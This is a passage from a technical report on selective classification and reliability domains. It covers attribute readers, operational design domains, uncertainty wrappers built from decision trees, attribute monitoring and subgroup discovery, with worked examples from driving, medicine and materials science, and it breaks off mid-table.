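A system can abstain based on a group's error rate only if it can tell, before it answers, whether an input belongs to the group. Some groups in the fairness studies can't be identified that early, such as patients with fluid around the lung but no chest tube. A hospital can see that there is no tube, but it is using the network to find out whether there is fluid.

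### What makes an attribute usable

An attribute can help to define a reliability domain if it meets three conditions:

- a person can name it and check it on an example
- the system can read it in use without knowing the true label
- the classifier's error rate depends on it

Distance from the training data in feature space fails the first condition. The day of the week is easy to name and to read, but it is probably unrelated to whether a classifier recognises a traffic sign. Rain meets all three conditions if the classifier makes more mistakes when it rains.

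An attribute can also be too coarse. "No chest tube" covers both healthy people and undiagnosed patients, so a low error rate on the healthy people can hide a high error rate on the patients.

The attribute must also mean the same thing in use as in the calibration set. Suppose annotators mark a photograph as rainy when they can see drops, but the car reports rain when its wipers are on. The car then applies an error rate measured on photographs with visible drops to photographs taken with its wipers on.

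### From a system's specification to image attributes

In safety engineering, the attributes usually come from the operational design domain (ODD). *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend et al., 2026) explains that a car should engage its automated driving system only inside the ODD. In conditions where reliable performance is not assured, such as a road without markings, the car should start a safe fallback or not engage the system. Many markets, including Germany, legally require compliance with the ODD.

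An ODD describes the world around a whole system, but a classifier receives only pixels. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes how aerospace engineers start from the conditions the whole product will face and allocate all or some of them to each subsystem, so that every layer of the design, including the learned component, has its own ODD.

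Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024), in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, worked through an example, a camera system that detects drones over sensitive sites. Experts wrote scenarios, such as a 50-centimetre drone approaching at one metre per second on a clear winter afternoon, and turned them into limits on the system's surroundings. The engineers then wrote limits for the images. The two sets correspond roughly as follows:

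| Limit on the surroundings | Limit on the images |
|---|---|
| Drones measure 0.5 to 1 metre | Objects are 20 to 400 pixels across, 95% of them under 100 |
| Light ranges from sunny to slightly cloudy | Mean brightness lies in a set range |
| The site is urban, suburban or rural | The main patterns in the image repeat at intervals of more than 20 pixels |
| Drones can enter from the side | Object positions are spread evenly over the image |

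(The paper gives the object sizes in square pixels, but its check of the data counts boxes smaller than 100 by 100, so the figures are presumably side lengths.)

A program can compute mean brightness exactly, but this measure loses some of the original meaning, because a dark building that fills the frame can lower it as much as dusk does. The limit on positions can't be used for abstention, because it describes a collection of images and no single image can violate it. It did help the engineers find a fault in their training data, where 70% of the objects lay in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on these images might have missed drones at the edge. The engineers tiled copies of each image around the original and cut out windows at random, which moved the drones off centre.

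Some conditions need no check at run time because the choice of installation site can make them rare. For example, distant aeroplanes can look like drones, so Belcaid and colleagues suggest not installing the system near airports.

Some environments can't be reduced to a list of limits, which *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) describes as a basic difference between machine learning and ordinary software. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for auditors, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) ask developers to define the boundary with numbers where they can, and to give at least qualitative or semantic requirements where they can't. They also suggest dividing the space of attributes into a grid and checking that every cell contains data. For a machine that sorts apples, this means testing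 every combination of colour, variety and size. The number of cells grows quickly, though, and ten attributes with four values each give more than a million.

### Metadata and separate sensors

The descriptions that are easiest to obtain come from outside the image. A clock gives the time, a satellite receiver gives the location, and a rain gauge gives the rainfall. Their main advantage is that they don't depend on the image, so fog that causes the classifier to make errors doesn't affect a clock.

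Their weakness is that they describe the circumstances in which a picture was taken, not the picture itself. The drone system's ODD runs from 6 am to 10 pm, which includes several hours of darkness in a European winter, so the time alone doesn't show whether it is light. A program could calculate the sun's height from the date, time and place, but this wouldn't account for tunnels and street lamps. A rain gauge at a weather station can miss a shower two streets away.

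A separate sensor can also be weak where the system needs it. The drone system's radar has a range of 5 kilometres and labels objects as drones, birds or other things. It performs poorly on small objects, so the system uses the camera to confirm what they are. Belcaid and colleagues also considered the radar's aim too unreliable to assume that a drone would appear in the middle of the picture.

### Human annotation

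People can describe things that no sensor measures, such as a worn road marking or a half-hidden sign, but doing so takes time. Ünal and colleagues collected 2,320 road images to represent 232 elements of an operational design domain. Deciding whether each element was present in each image would have taken 538,240 judgments. They instead gave each image one label, for its most prominent element, which limited what they could measure.

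Annotators also make mistakes, so Poretschkin and colleagues require developers to document how the labels were created and checked, for example by having two people look at each one.

Human annotation suits a calibration set better than a deployed system, because a person who has to describe every image could often classify it instead. Annotation can still work in deployment when describing is easier than classifying. For example, a hospital assistant can note that an X-ray is blurred without being able to diagnose the patient. Otherwise, a program has to infer the attributes of each input, and it will get some of them wrong.

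### Trained attribute predictors

A designer with enough annotated images can train a network to predict the attributes. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAP*, measured how often such networks err on medical images. The attributes were findings that doctors use in diagnosis, such as haemorrhages in the retina or irregular streaks in a mole. For each finding, the network also estimated its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, and it abstained on that finding if the uncertainty was too high. The attribute predictor was thus a selective classifier itself:

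| Dataset | Error rate on all findings | Error rate after filtering | Share of findings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (DDR) | 18.3% | 11.0% | 70% |
| Breast ultrasound (BrEaST) | 23.3% | 9.6% | 60% |
| Skin (PH2) | 20.6% | 13.7% | 84% |
| Knee X-ray (OAI) | 6.8% | 2.4% | 80% |
| Blood cells (WBCatt) | 8.2% | 2.7% | 76% |

Filtering helped on all five datasets, but it also removed many correct findings. Of every 1,000 findings on the ultrasound images, the filter discarded 404, about 229 of which were correct. The figures for skin and ultrasound are rough because those datasets contain only 200 and 256 images, respectively.

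To see what such errors do to a reliability domain, take the traffic-sign classifier from the start, which is wrong on 1.25% of daylight photographs and 6.75% of night ones. It answers only by day. Suppose that a network decides whether it is day, with the error rates from the ultrasound images, and that its mistakes are equally common by day and night and unrelated to the classifier's. Each cell gives coverage and then selective risk:

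| Day or night reading | Calibration set, 20% night | In use, 80% night |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80%, 1.25% | 20%, 1.25% |
| Wrong for 23% of photographs | 66%, 1.6% | 34%, 4.2% |
| Filtered: 60% kept, 10% of those wrong | 44%, 1.4% | 16%, 2.9% |

A system that answers only by day has the same risk when the nights get longer, provided it always reads day and night correctly. If it mistakes some night photographs for day, it answers those too, and the risk rises with their number. Errors in the attribute therefore weaken one of the main reasons for using a reliability domain, which is that its error rate should stay the same when the mix of conditions changes. The risk would be higher still if the same dark, blurred photographs misled both networks.

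The designer should also count the classifier's errors using the attribute values that the network reports, not those from annotators. If she used the annotators' values, she would expect a risk of 1.25% but get 1.6%, even if nothing had changed.

Errors accumulate when a description uses several attributes. If each attribute is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a description with two attributes is entirely right 81% of the time, and one with five only 59%. Filtering has a similar effect. If the system keeps 76% of the readings of each attribute, again independently, it has all the attributes of a three-attribute description for only 44% of inputs.

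Nahiduzzaman and colleagues reduced this problem by using fewer findings. Their program, ReCAP, selects one finding at a time, choosing the one predicted to best separate different diagnoses. It stops when little doubt remains, then drops any finding that hardly affects the result. The share of correct diagnoses that rested on at least one wrong finding fell from 27.1% with the best earlier method to 9.6%. The average number of findings fell from 4.7 to 2.0. On the blood-cell images, ReCAP's findings were also more reliable than those of three other methods using the same number of findings, so the improvement came partly from which findings it chose.

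### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers written questions about an image, so users can add an attribute without the new annotations that a trained predictor would need. Ünal and colleagues tested whether such models could recognise the elements of an operational design domain (ODD) without training for the task.

Their 232 elements were 96 kinds of scenery, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 weather conditions and 42 other conditions that can cause trouble, such as signs that are hard to read. Each element had ten images, mostly taken in daylight in the European Union, Britain or the United States. The researchers measured *recall*, the share of images for which the model reported the labelled element. They could not measure *precision*, the share of the model's reports that are right, because an image labelled with one element may well contain others.

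They tried nine prompting strategies on GPT-4o:

- A plain list of all 232 elements gave a recall of .40.
- Splitting the list among five "experts", each with its own prompt for one category, gave .59.
- Adding step-by-step instructions for each expert gave .73, the best result.
- Asking the model to check its first answers gave .36.
- Asking it to identify the type of road first, and then only the elements that fit, gave .22.

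Ünal and colleagues attribute the poor results of the last two to early mistakes that carry over into later steps. The best strategy sent the image to the model five times and used more than 24,000 tokens of instructions per image, about 18 times as many as the plain list. Some of its advantage may also come from longer answers. Recall doesn't penalize wrong labels, so a model that listed all 232 elements every time would have a recall of 1. Five experts have more chances to name the right element than one, and the instructions let the weather expert give two labels when unsure.

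To measure precision, the researchers used Mapillary Vistas, a set of street photographs in which annotators had marked every object. Its categories are fewer and more common:

| Model | Recall, 232 elements | Recall, weather only | Recall, Mapillary | Precision, Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .73 | .69 | .98 | .71 |
| GPT-4o | .72 | .72 | .92 | .82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .67 | .77 | .91 | .80 |
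| Molmo-72B | .45 | .32 | .94 | .46 |

The high recall on Mapillary is weak evidence of recall in rarer conditions, which matter more for safety. Precision matters too, because a false report that the car has left its ODD can cause it to stop in dense traffic. Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of .73 is too low for a car to rely on by itself, but high enough for work such as auditing a route in advance, where people can correct the mistakes. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better. The weather figures come from only 120 images, and Maverick's lead over Gemini on that set is about ten images.

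### When the prompt contains the class name

CLIP, the model that matches images with text, can also read attributes by scoring how well an image fits a phrase such as "red" or "has seeds". In a popular method by Menon and Vondrick, a language model lists such descriptors for each class. CLIP then compares the image with phrases such as "strawberry, which is red" and picks the class with the highest average score, so the descriptors seem to explain the answer.

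Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tested this by deleting the class name from the phrases. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on sketches of the same classes:

| Text that CLIP compares with the image | ImageNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 55.3% | 31.6% |
| Class name and descriptors | 59.5% | 33.8% |
| Descriptors alone | 15.5% | 9.6% |
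| Five descriptors per class, chosen using images | 19.4% | 10.6% |
| The same, from a larger list of attributes | 23.8% | 14.4% |

Most of the accuracy came from the class name. Gare and colleagues attribute this to the language model writing the descriptors from the name alone, without access to the images. For example, it describes strawberries as red, but the strawberries in the sketches have no colour. Using training images to choose from the same list of descriptors raised accuracy by 3.9 points. Accuracy reached 45.5% with the larger list, 16 images per class, and no limit of five.

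A high score for "strawberry, which is red" is poor evidence that anything in the image is red, because the word "strawberry" may account for most of the score. This matters most for methods that check a prediction against the attributes of its class. If the description includes the name of the predicted class, the score mostly reflects the prediction and can't be used to detect a mistake in it. Scoring "red" alone is a better test of whether the image is red, and Gare and colleagues chose their attributes this way.

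However, removing the class name doesn't make the score accurate. The experiment measured how well descriptors identify a class, not how often each descriptor is true of the image. Many classes are red, so even perfect readings of five attributes might not separate 1,000 classes. Finding the error rate of "red" would require comparing its scores with human judgments of redness.

### Monitoring the attributes

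An attribute reader that was accurate during calibration can become less accurate later, for instance when a sensor ages. *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) proposes the Attribute Reliability Monitor (ARM), which checks each attribute separately for signs of unreliability and doesn't need ground-truth labels.

Mousist tested it on a small vision-language model that estimates how much of a thermal satellite image consists of water, cloud, land and so on. ARM puts the same request to the model in six different wordings. For each attribute, it computes the disagreement among the six answers as the root mean square of the differences between all 15 pairs. It then compares this with the usual disagreement on clean images and updates a running total S:

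S ← max(0, S + z − 0.25)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the disagreement exceeds its usual level. When S passes 14.54, ARM suspends the attribute. One odd image has little effect, but if disagreement stays one standard deviation above normal, S grows by 0.75 per image and ARM suspends the attribute after 20 images. Mousist set the limit by simulation, so that 675 clean images in a row would cause a false alarm for any attribute only 5% of the time.

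He then degraded the images in five steps, either by adding vertical bands or by blurring them. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of the image, in percentage points:

| Attribute | Clean images | Strongest banding | Strongest blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6.0 | 5.6 | 9.7 (suspended) |
| Clouds | 12.8 | 15.0 | 13.4 (suspended) |
| Ice or snow | 2.7 | 20.3 (suspended) | 2.5 (suspended) |
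| Land | 18.3 | 25.1 (suspended) | 19.9 (suspended) |
| Cloud shadow | 4.8 | 6.5 (suspended) | 5.3 (suspended) |
| Cloud shadow over water | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The error had risen by the end in seven of the eight suspensions. The exception was ice or snow under blur, where the estimates improved slightly. ARM also missed a rise of about two points for clouds under banding. It detected the largest failure, ice or snow under banding, at the second of the five steps.

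ARM detects only changes in disagreement. The estimates for land were off by 18 points on clean images, and ARM treated this as normal. It would also miss a fault that led all six wordings to the same wrong answer. The evidence comes from one model and 135 overlapping patches of only 15 scenes. Every monitored image was degraded, so the 5% false alarm rate comes only from the simulation.

ARM leaves the handling of a suspended attribute to the rest of the system. If a reliability domain depends on that attribute, the system can read the attribute from another source, use a domain that doesn't depend on it, or abstain.

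## Decision trees that assign an error bound to each kind of input

Even when a system can read an input's attributes, the designer must decide which combinations of them count as one kind of input and measure the classifier's error rate on each kind. If every combination is a separate kind, there are soon too many to collect enough data for each. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, use a decision tree to choose the combinations. They call their method an *uncertainty wrapper* because it surrounds an existing classifier without changing it. For each prediction, the wrapper outputs an upper bound on the probability that the prediction is wrong.

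A designer can turn the tree into a selective classifier by setting a limit on the error bound. The system abstains on any input whose bound is above the limit, and the remaining kinds of input form the reliability domain.

Most of the evidence on wrappers comes from one group at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE. The institute says that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning published in January 2024, gives wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements. Kläs was deputy chairman of the project that produced the specification.

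### Model fit, input quality and scope compliance

The wrapper separates three reasons why a prediction may be wrong:

- *Model fit*: the classifier has limits of its own, for example because it had too few training examples, so it makes some errors even on good images.
- *Input quality*: rain, backlight or a dirty lens makes the task harder and adds further errors.
- *Scope compliance*: the input may come from outside the *target application scope*, which is another name for the operational design domain.

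*Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* (2021) illustrates the difference between poor-quality and out-of-scope inputs with a classifier for German traffic signs. A blurred photograph taken in Germany is in scope despite its poor quality, while a perfect photograph taken in France is out of scope. The difference matters because developers can collect blurred German photographs and count the classifier's errors on them, but they can't collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

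### Building the tree

A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through the questions ends in a group called a leaf. Designers build and use the wrapper as follows:

1. List the *quality factors*, which are attributes that could affect the error rate within the scope, and find a source for each, such as a rain sensor.
2. Run the classifier on labelled examples, and record the factors for each one along with whether the prediction was right.
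3. Grow a tree on these records. The program finds the question that best separates wrong predictions from right ones, splits the examples accordingly, and repeats this within each part up to a set depth.
4. Sort a calibration set with the finished tree and count the errors in each leaf. Merge any leaf that has too few examples with its neighbour.
5. Convert each count into an upper confidence bound on the leaf's error rate, as in the 2017 threshold algorithm.
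6. For each new input, find its leaf and look up the bound.
7. Estimate the probability that the input is out of scope, and combine it with the bound.

Steps 3 and 4 need different data because the program chooses questions that fit the training records, including patterns that occur there by chance. The training records can include as much fog as sunshine, so that the tree has enough foggy examples to learn from, but the calibration set must contain each condition about as often as the system will encounter it.

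The 2,000 traffic-sign photographs from the start of the report could serve as a calibration set for a tree with two questions, one about daylight and one about rain. At 95% confidence for each leaf, the Clopper–Pearson bounds are:

| Leaf | Photographs | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 1,200 | 12 | 1% | 1.6% |
| Day, rain | 400 | 8 | 2% | 3.6% |
| Night, dry | 300 | 15 | 5% | 7.6% |
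| Night, rain | 100 | 12 | 12% | 19% |

With a 2% error limit, using the bounds instead of the observed error rates reduces coverage from 80% to 60%, because the classifier then accepts only the dry daylight photographs rather than all of them.

### Adding the chance of being out of scope

Let u_q be the bound for the leaf and u_s the estimated probability that the input is out of scope. The wrapper's final estimate is

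u = (1 − u_s) · u_q + u_s = 1 − (1 − u_q)(1 − u_s)

The first term is the chance that the input is in scope and the prediction is wrong. The second term treats every out-of-scope prediction as wrong. Kläs and Sembach make this worst-case assumption because they can't obtain representative samples from outside the scope.

In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give three error bounds, each at 99.99% confidence, for a classifier that has just reported a 50 km/h speed limit. In dry weather in Germany, the probability of an error is below 0.2%. In rain of 7 millimetres per hour, it is below 1.7%. In New York, the bound is 100% whatever the weather. If the car were near the French border and had a 1% chance of being in France, the bound for rain would rise from 1.7% to 2.7%.

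A satellite receiver can determine which country a car is in, but other departures from the scope, such as newly redesigned stop signs, are harder to detect. Fraunhofer IESE has proposed detecting them by measuring the statistical distance between new inputs and the development data. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, recommend such detectors but doubt that a safety argument should rely on a number from them. Developers can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on in-scope inputs, but not what share of all possible out-of-scope inputs it misses.

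Kläs and colleagues use the same formula to work out how good a classifier's test results must be before it goes into a car. In their example, the car may overlook at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning. If testing is the only evidence and the labels are perfect, then fewer than 149 missed signs among 100,000 test images are enough to meet this target with 99.99% confidence. The table shows how other evidence changes the failure rate that testing must rule out:

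| Evidence taken into account | Perfect labels | 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| A 0.05% chance of being out of scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A monitor that flags at least 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| A location check that detects 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Each row includes the evidence in the rows above it. Wrong labels have a large effect because Kläs and colleagues assume that each one hides a real failure. With testing alone, accounting for wrong labels reduces the number of misses allowed from under 149 to under 64. Estimating the chance of leaving the scope usually requires expert judgment, so the final figure is only partly statistical.

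The 0.2% target is a generalized risk, so a component that put a warning on every image would meet it. A designer therefore also needs to set a minimum coverage.

### What detail costs

Adding questions to the tree makes each leaf more specific but leaves fewer calibration examples in it. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 calibration examples. If they all fall into one leaf, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence. If the tree divides them into twenty leaves of 50, the bound for each leaf is 5.8%. A system that answers only when the bound is at most 1% would answer every input with the first tree and none with the second.

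Each of the twenty bounds also has up to a 5% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 64%. Dividing the 5% by twenty brings the overall chance back to 5%, but raises each bound to 11.3%.

The designer can still pool the twenty leaves, and their joint error rate has the same bound of 0.3% as before. This bound holds only while the twenty kinds of input arrive in the same proportions, whereas the separate bounds are higher but hold for any mix.

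Adding a question to the tree can be useful if error rates really differ between the groups it separates. In the traffic-sign example, separating day from night lets the system answer by day with a low risk. Separating wet days from dry ones is less useful. Without that question, the daylight leaf would contain 20 errors in 1,600 photographs and have a bound of 1.8%, so the system could answer on all daylight photographs and keep its coverage of 80%. The question about rain would start to matter if rain became much more common than it was in the calibration set.

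The published wrappers use far stricter confidence levels than 95%, which partly compensates for the number of leaves. A tree with eight levels of questions has up to 256 leaves. At 99.9% confidence per leaf, the chance that any bound fails is at most about 23%, and at 99.99%, about 2.5%. But at 99.99%, a leaf without errors needs three times as many examples as at 95% to reach the same bound.

### Hard boundaries between leaves

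A tree can give very different estimates for almost identical inputs. If it separates nearer from farther pedestrians at 15 metres, with bounds of 2% and 8%, the estimate quadruples when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, point out that this doesn't invalidate the statistics, because each bound describes the average over its leaf. But the jump is unintuitive, and a noisy distance sensor could make the system switch back and forth between answering and abstaining.

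They tried to soften the boundaries in three ways:

- A *random forest* averages the estimates of many trees, which have their boundaries in different places.
- A *fuzzy tree* assigns an input partly to one branch and partly to another. A pedestrian halfway between two branches with bounds of 2% and 8% would get 5%.
- A *soft tree* does the same with weights that follow an S-shaped curve.

They also tested forests of fuzzy trees and of soft trees. The images came from CARLA, a driving simulator, and showed pedestrians up to 25 metres away in a town. An existing network, YOLOv3, had to locate each pedestrian. The trees received each pedestrian's distance, how much of the pedestrian was hidden, and the simulated weather. The roughly 1.2 million training records covered all kinds of weather evenly. In the calibration and evaluation sets, which had about 400,000 records each, the weather followed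 ten years of German observations.

The researchers compared the estimates by *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. Lower is better. Giving every image the overall error rate would score .203. They also split each score into two parts by grouping the images that received the same estimate. *Unspecificity* is high if the groups mix right and wrong predictions, and *unreliability* is high if a group's estimate differs from its observed error rate:

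| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | .122 | .121 | .001 |
| Random forest | .119 | .006 | .113 |
| Fuzzy tree | .136 | .013 | .123 |
| Soft tree | .162 | .000 | .162 |

Gerber and colleagues conclude that softening makes the estimates more specific but much less reliable and more overconfident, so designers face a trade-off. The last two columns may not support this conclusion. A soft tree can give nearly every image a slightly different estimate, which would leave most groups with one image each. The observed error rate of a one-image group is either 0% or 100%, so unspecificity is almost zero regardless of how good the estimates are, and the rest of the Brier score is counted as unreliability. The soft tree's figures fit this explanation, since an unspecificity of zero would otherwise mean that the tree separated right from wrong predictions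 perfectly.

On the overall Brier score, which doesn't depend on the grouping, the random forest was 2% better than the single tree, and the fuzzy and soft methods were 11% to 34% worse. The alternatives therefore offer little or no improvement, and they lose the single tree's error bound, which comes from counting errors on a kind of input that a person can describe. An average over many leaves isn't based on such a count. It is also harder to explain, because a fuzzy tree with eight levels can use up to 256 leaves in a single estimate.

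A designer who only wants to stop the system from switching back and forth could keep the hard boundaries and require a clear change in distance before the decision changes. Gerber and colleagues still recommend hard boundaries for factors that are discontinuous.

### Traffic signs seen several times

A car approaching a sign usually photographs it many times. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, let a network classify up to ten images of each sign in turn and took the most common answer so far. On average, this reduced the error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%. After the tenth image, the error rate was 3.7%.

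The vote also needs an error bound. Multiplying the bounds of the separate images is correct only if their errors are independent. Two images with bounds of 10% would then have a combined bound of 1%, but if the same dirt on the lens spoils both, the second image adds little information. Groß and colleagues instead gave the tree four more factors: the share of past answers that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different answers, and the total certainty of the answers that agree with the vote.

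They used 1,307 filmed approaches to German traffic signs, to which a program added nine kinds of defect, including rain, darkness, haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. Real weather records and street locations determined how often each combination occurred in the calibration and test sets. The trees had up to eight levels and at least 200 calibration examples per leaf, and the bounds had 99.9% confidence. *Overconfidence* in the table is the part of the Brier score that comes from estimates below the observed error rate:

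| Answer | Error estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest image | Bound for that image | .066 | .00001 |
| Majority vote | Bound for the latest image | .050 | .00004 |
| Majority vote | Product of all bounds | .049 | .00560 |
| Majority vote | Highest bound | .059 | .00000 |
| Majority vote | Lowest bound | .048 | .00018 |
| Majority vote | Tree with the new factors | .036 | .00000 |

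The new tree's best leaf contained 66% of the cases and had an error bound of 0.72%, far below the vote's overall error rate of 5.6%. A system with an error limit of 1% could therefore answer in those cases. The ordinary wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice the new tree's and applied to about half as many cases. Two of the new factors, the share of agreeing answers and their total certainty, were enough to produce the full improvement.

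These factors are easy to understand, but they describe the classifier's behaviour rather than the scene. A specification can exclude fog, but a driver can't use it to predict where seven out of ten answers will agree. The network's answers can also be wrong in the same way, and a dirty lens is one likely cause.

The 99.9% confidence may also be too optimistic. The binomial bound assumes independent examples, but the calibration images came from only 392 approaches, which the program copied 28 times with different defects. If only the approaches were independent, the bound would be 1.7% even with no errors, rather than 0.72%. The effective number of independent examples is probably between the number of approaches and the number of images. The observed error rates did stay within the bounds on the test set, which used 392 other approaches.

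### Blood cells

In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied the method outside driving for what they describe as the first time in print. In flow cytometry, a machine sends blood cells past a laser one by one and records how strongly each cell scatters light and glows with various fluorescent markers. Experts normally identify cell types by drawing boundaries on plots of these measurements. The researchers instead trained four small networks, one each to identify lymphocytes (a group of immune cells), B cells, T cells and natural killer cells.

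The data came from 100 healthy donors, each with one sample of about 65,000 measured events. Samples from 33 donors were used for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing. The basic quality factors were the marker intensities, because events with very low or very high values are usually easier to classify than those with intermediate ones. Other factors described how an event relates to the rest of its sample, such as how many similar events surround it and whether the network gave them the same label. The confidence level was 99%.

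The best factors depended on the cell type. For lymphocytes, adding the density of surrounding events helped lower the Brier score from .0031 to .0026. For natural killer cells, the best combination lowered it from .0051 to .0043. For B and T cells, on which the networks made very few errors, nothing improved on the basic factors. Adding the percentile rank of each marker made the score for natural killer cells worse, raising it from .0049 to .0059.

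Doctors need to know the share of each cell type in a sample, so the researchers added up the error bounds for individual events to bound that share. For example, a network might label 100 of 1,000 events as lymphocytes, with an error bound of 2% each, and the other 900 as not lymphocytes, with a bound of 0.5% each. Up to 2 of the 100 may be wrong and up to 4.5 of the 900 may be lymphocytes, so lymphocytes make up between 9.8% and 10.45% of the sample.

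In most samples, the range included the share that experts had found by hand, and it tended to be wide where the network and the experts disagreed. In one sample with a wide range, the network's boundaries looked more accurate than the experts' on closer inspection. In sample 18, however, the network was wrong and the range was too narrow to include the true share.

Jöckel and colleagues suggest that the failure may be due to dependence between events from the same donor. The calibration set had 2.3 million events but only 33 donors, and one unusual sample can produce thousands of errors. Even if none of the 33 donors had been unusual, this would only show with 99% confidence that fewer than 13% of donors are. The researchers reply that independent events would require an unrealistic number of blood samples. The difficulty is real, but it doesn't make the bound valid. A cautious designer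 could compute bounds from the number of donors instead, though they would be much higher.

The study didn't test the scope part of the wrapper, because all samples came from the intended scope. Every donor was healthy, so the bounds may not hold for sick patients, whose blood a hospital would most want to examine.

### Factors that nobody listed

A leaf's bound applies to the average error rate across its inputs. Suppose the leaf for dry daylight contains 1,000 photographs and 10 errors, which gives a bound of 1.7% at 95% confidence. The lens was steamed up in 50 of the photographs, and these account for 8 of the errors. The error rate is 16% with a steamed-up lens and 0.2% without. If nobody listed steam as a quality factor, all 1,000 photographs get the same 1.7% bound.

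The bound is still correct as long as 5% of the photographs have a steamed-up lens. In a cold winter, that share might rise to 30%. The error rate in the leaf would then be 4.9%, almost three times the bound, and readings of rain and daylight would not reveal the change. Listing steam as a factor would solve the problem if the car could detect it and the designer had enough photographs taken through a steamed-up lens for a separate leaf.

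The driving studies give little evidence about this risk. In both, the researchers chose the defects and generated images to match, so their list of factors was more likely to include the relevant ones than any list for real roads. In Gerber and colleagues' study, the trees also received the simulator's own weather settings, which avoids the errors that a real rain sensor or attribute predictor would introduce.

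One of the two safeguards Groß and colleagues offer is that domain experts can read the tree and check it, which is impossible with a bound computed from hundreds of internal features. An expert who knows about steamed-up lenses might notice that they are missing from the tree. But nothing in the tree shows that something is missing, so this check depends on what the expert already knows.

Kläs and colleagues also recommend out-of-scope detectors as a final safeguard against anything the developers overlooked. Such a detector could catch a new kind of defect that makes images look unlike the development data. It would probably not flag new photographs with steam, because 5% of the calibration photographs already have it.

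## Searching for describable regions where a model is right or wrong

The decision tree in an uncertainty wrapper must assign every input to a leaf. A designer can instead search for regions that have a short description and an unusual error rate, and leave all other inputs undescribed. A region with a low error rate is a candidate for a reliability domain, and one with a high error rate is a warning that the model may be wrong there.

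### Subgroup discovery

The usual method is *subgroup discovery*. According to *Big-Data-Driven Materials Science and its FAIR Data Infrastructure* (2019), it dates from the early 1990s, when large databases created a need for readable descriptions of their contents. Its original purpose was to find groups that differ from the data as a whole. For example, one property may seem to fall as another rises across the whole dataset, although it rises within each of two groups.

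To apply the method to a model's errors, a designer needs three things:

- a list of simple conditions, such as "day" or "dry", which a program can join with AND
- an objective, which gives each combination of conditions a score
- a search for the combination with the highest score

Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, use an objective called *impact*:

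impact = coverage × (overall error − error inside the region)

Coverage here is the share of inputs that lie in the region, which is also the system's coverage if it answers only there. For the 2,000 traffic-sign photographs, with an overall error rate of 2.35%, three of the possible regions score as follows:

| Region | Coverage | Error rate | Impact (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 1.25% | 0.88 |
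| Day AND dry | 60% | 1% | 0.81 |
| Dry | 75% | 1.8% | 0.41 |

"Day" scores higher because adding "dry" shrinks the region by a quarter but reduces error only slightly. A designer who cares more about low error than about size can give size less weight by raising coverage to a power below 1. She can also reverse the sign of the difference to find regions where the model fails.

Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a description can require, exclude or ignore, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Sutton and colleagues use *branch and bound*, which skips any family of regions that can't contain the highest-scoring one. Suppose the program has already calculated an impact of 0.88 for "day" and now considers "night". The best possible region within "night" would contain its 373 correct predictions and none of its errors, for an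 impact of 0.44. This is below 0.88, so the program drops every description that includes "night". In practice, this makes the search much faster than training the model, as long as the list of features is not too long.

### Materials models with similar averages and different regions

Sutton and colleagues studied models that predict a crystal's formation energy, a measure of its stability. Their 3,000 crystals were oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium, which are candidates for transparent conductors in solar cells and touch screens. The models predict a number instead of a class, so their error is how far the prediction is from the reference value.

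The models differ in how they represent a crystal. MBTR uses distances between pairs of atoms, SOAP uses each atom's surroundings within a fixed radius, and the n-gram model counts chains of bonded atoms. The atomic model uses only average properties of the elements and ignores how the atoms are arranged.

The first three representations consist of hundreds of numbers with no intuitive meaning. The researchers therefore described the regions with separate features that a chemist can understand, such as the composition and the shape of the unit cell (the block that repeats to form the crystal). They trained the models on 2,400 crystals, used another 500 to search for a region, and tested it on the last 100. They did this six times with different splits and kept the region that came up most often.

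The table gives errors on the test crystals in thousandths of an electronvolt per metal atom. A "large" error is one above 24.9, which is half the average energy gap between the most stable arrangement of the atoms and the next:

| Model | Average error, all crystals | Coverage of the region | Average error in the region | Large errors, all crystals | Large errors in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
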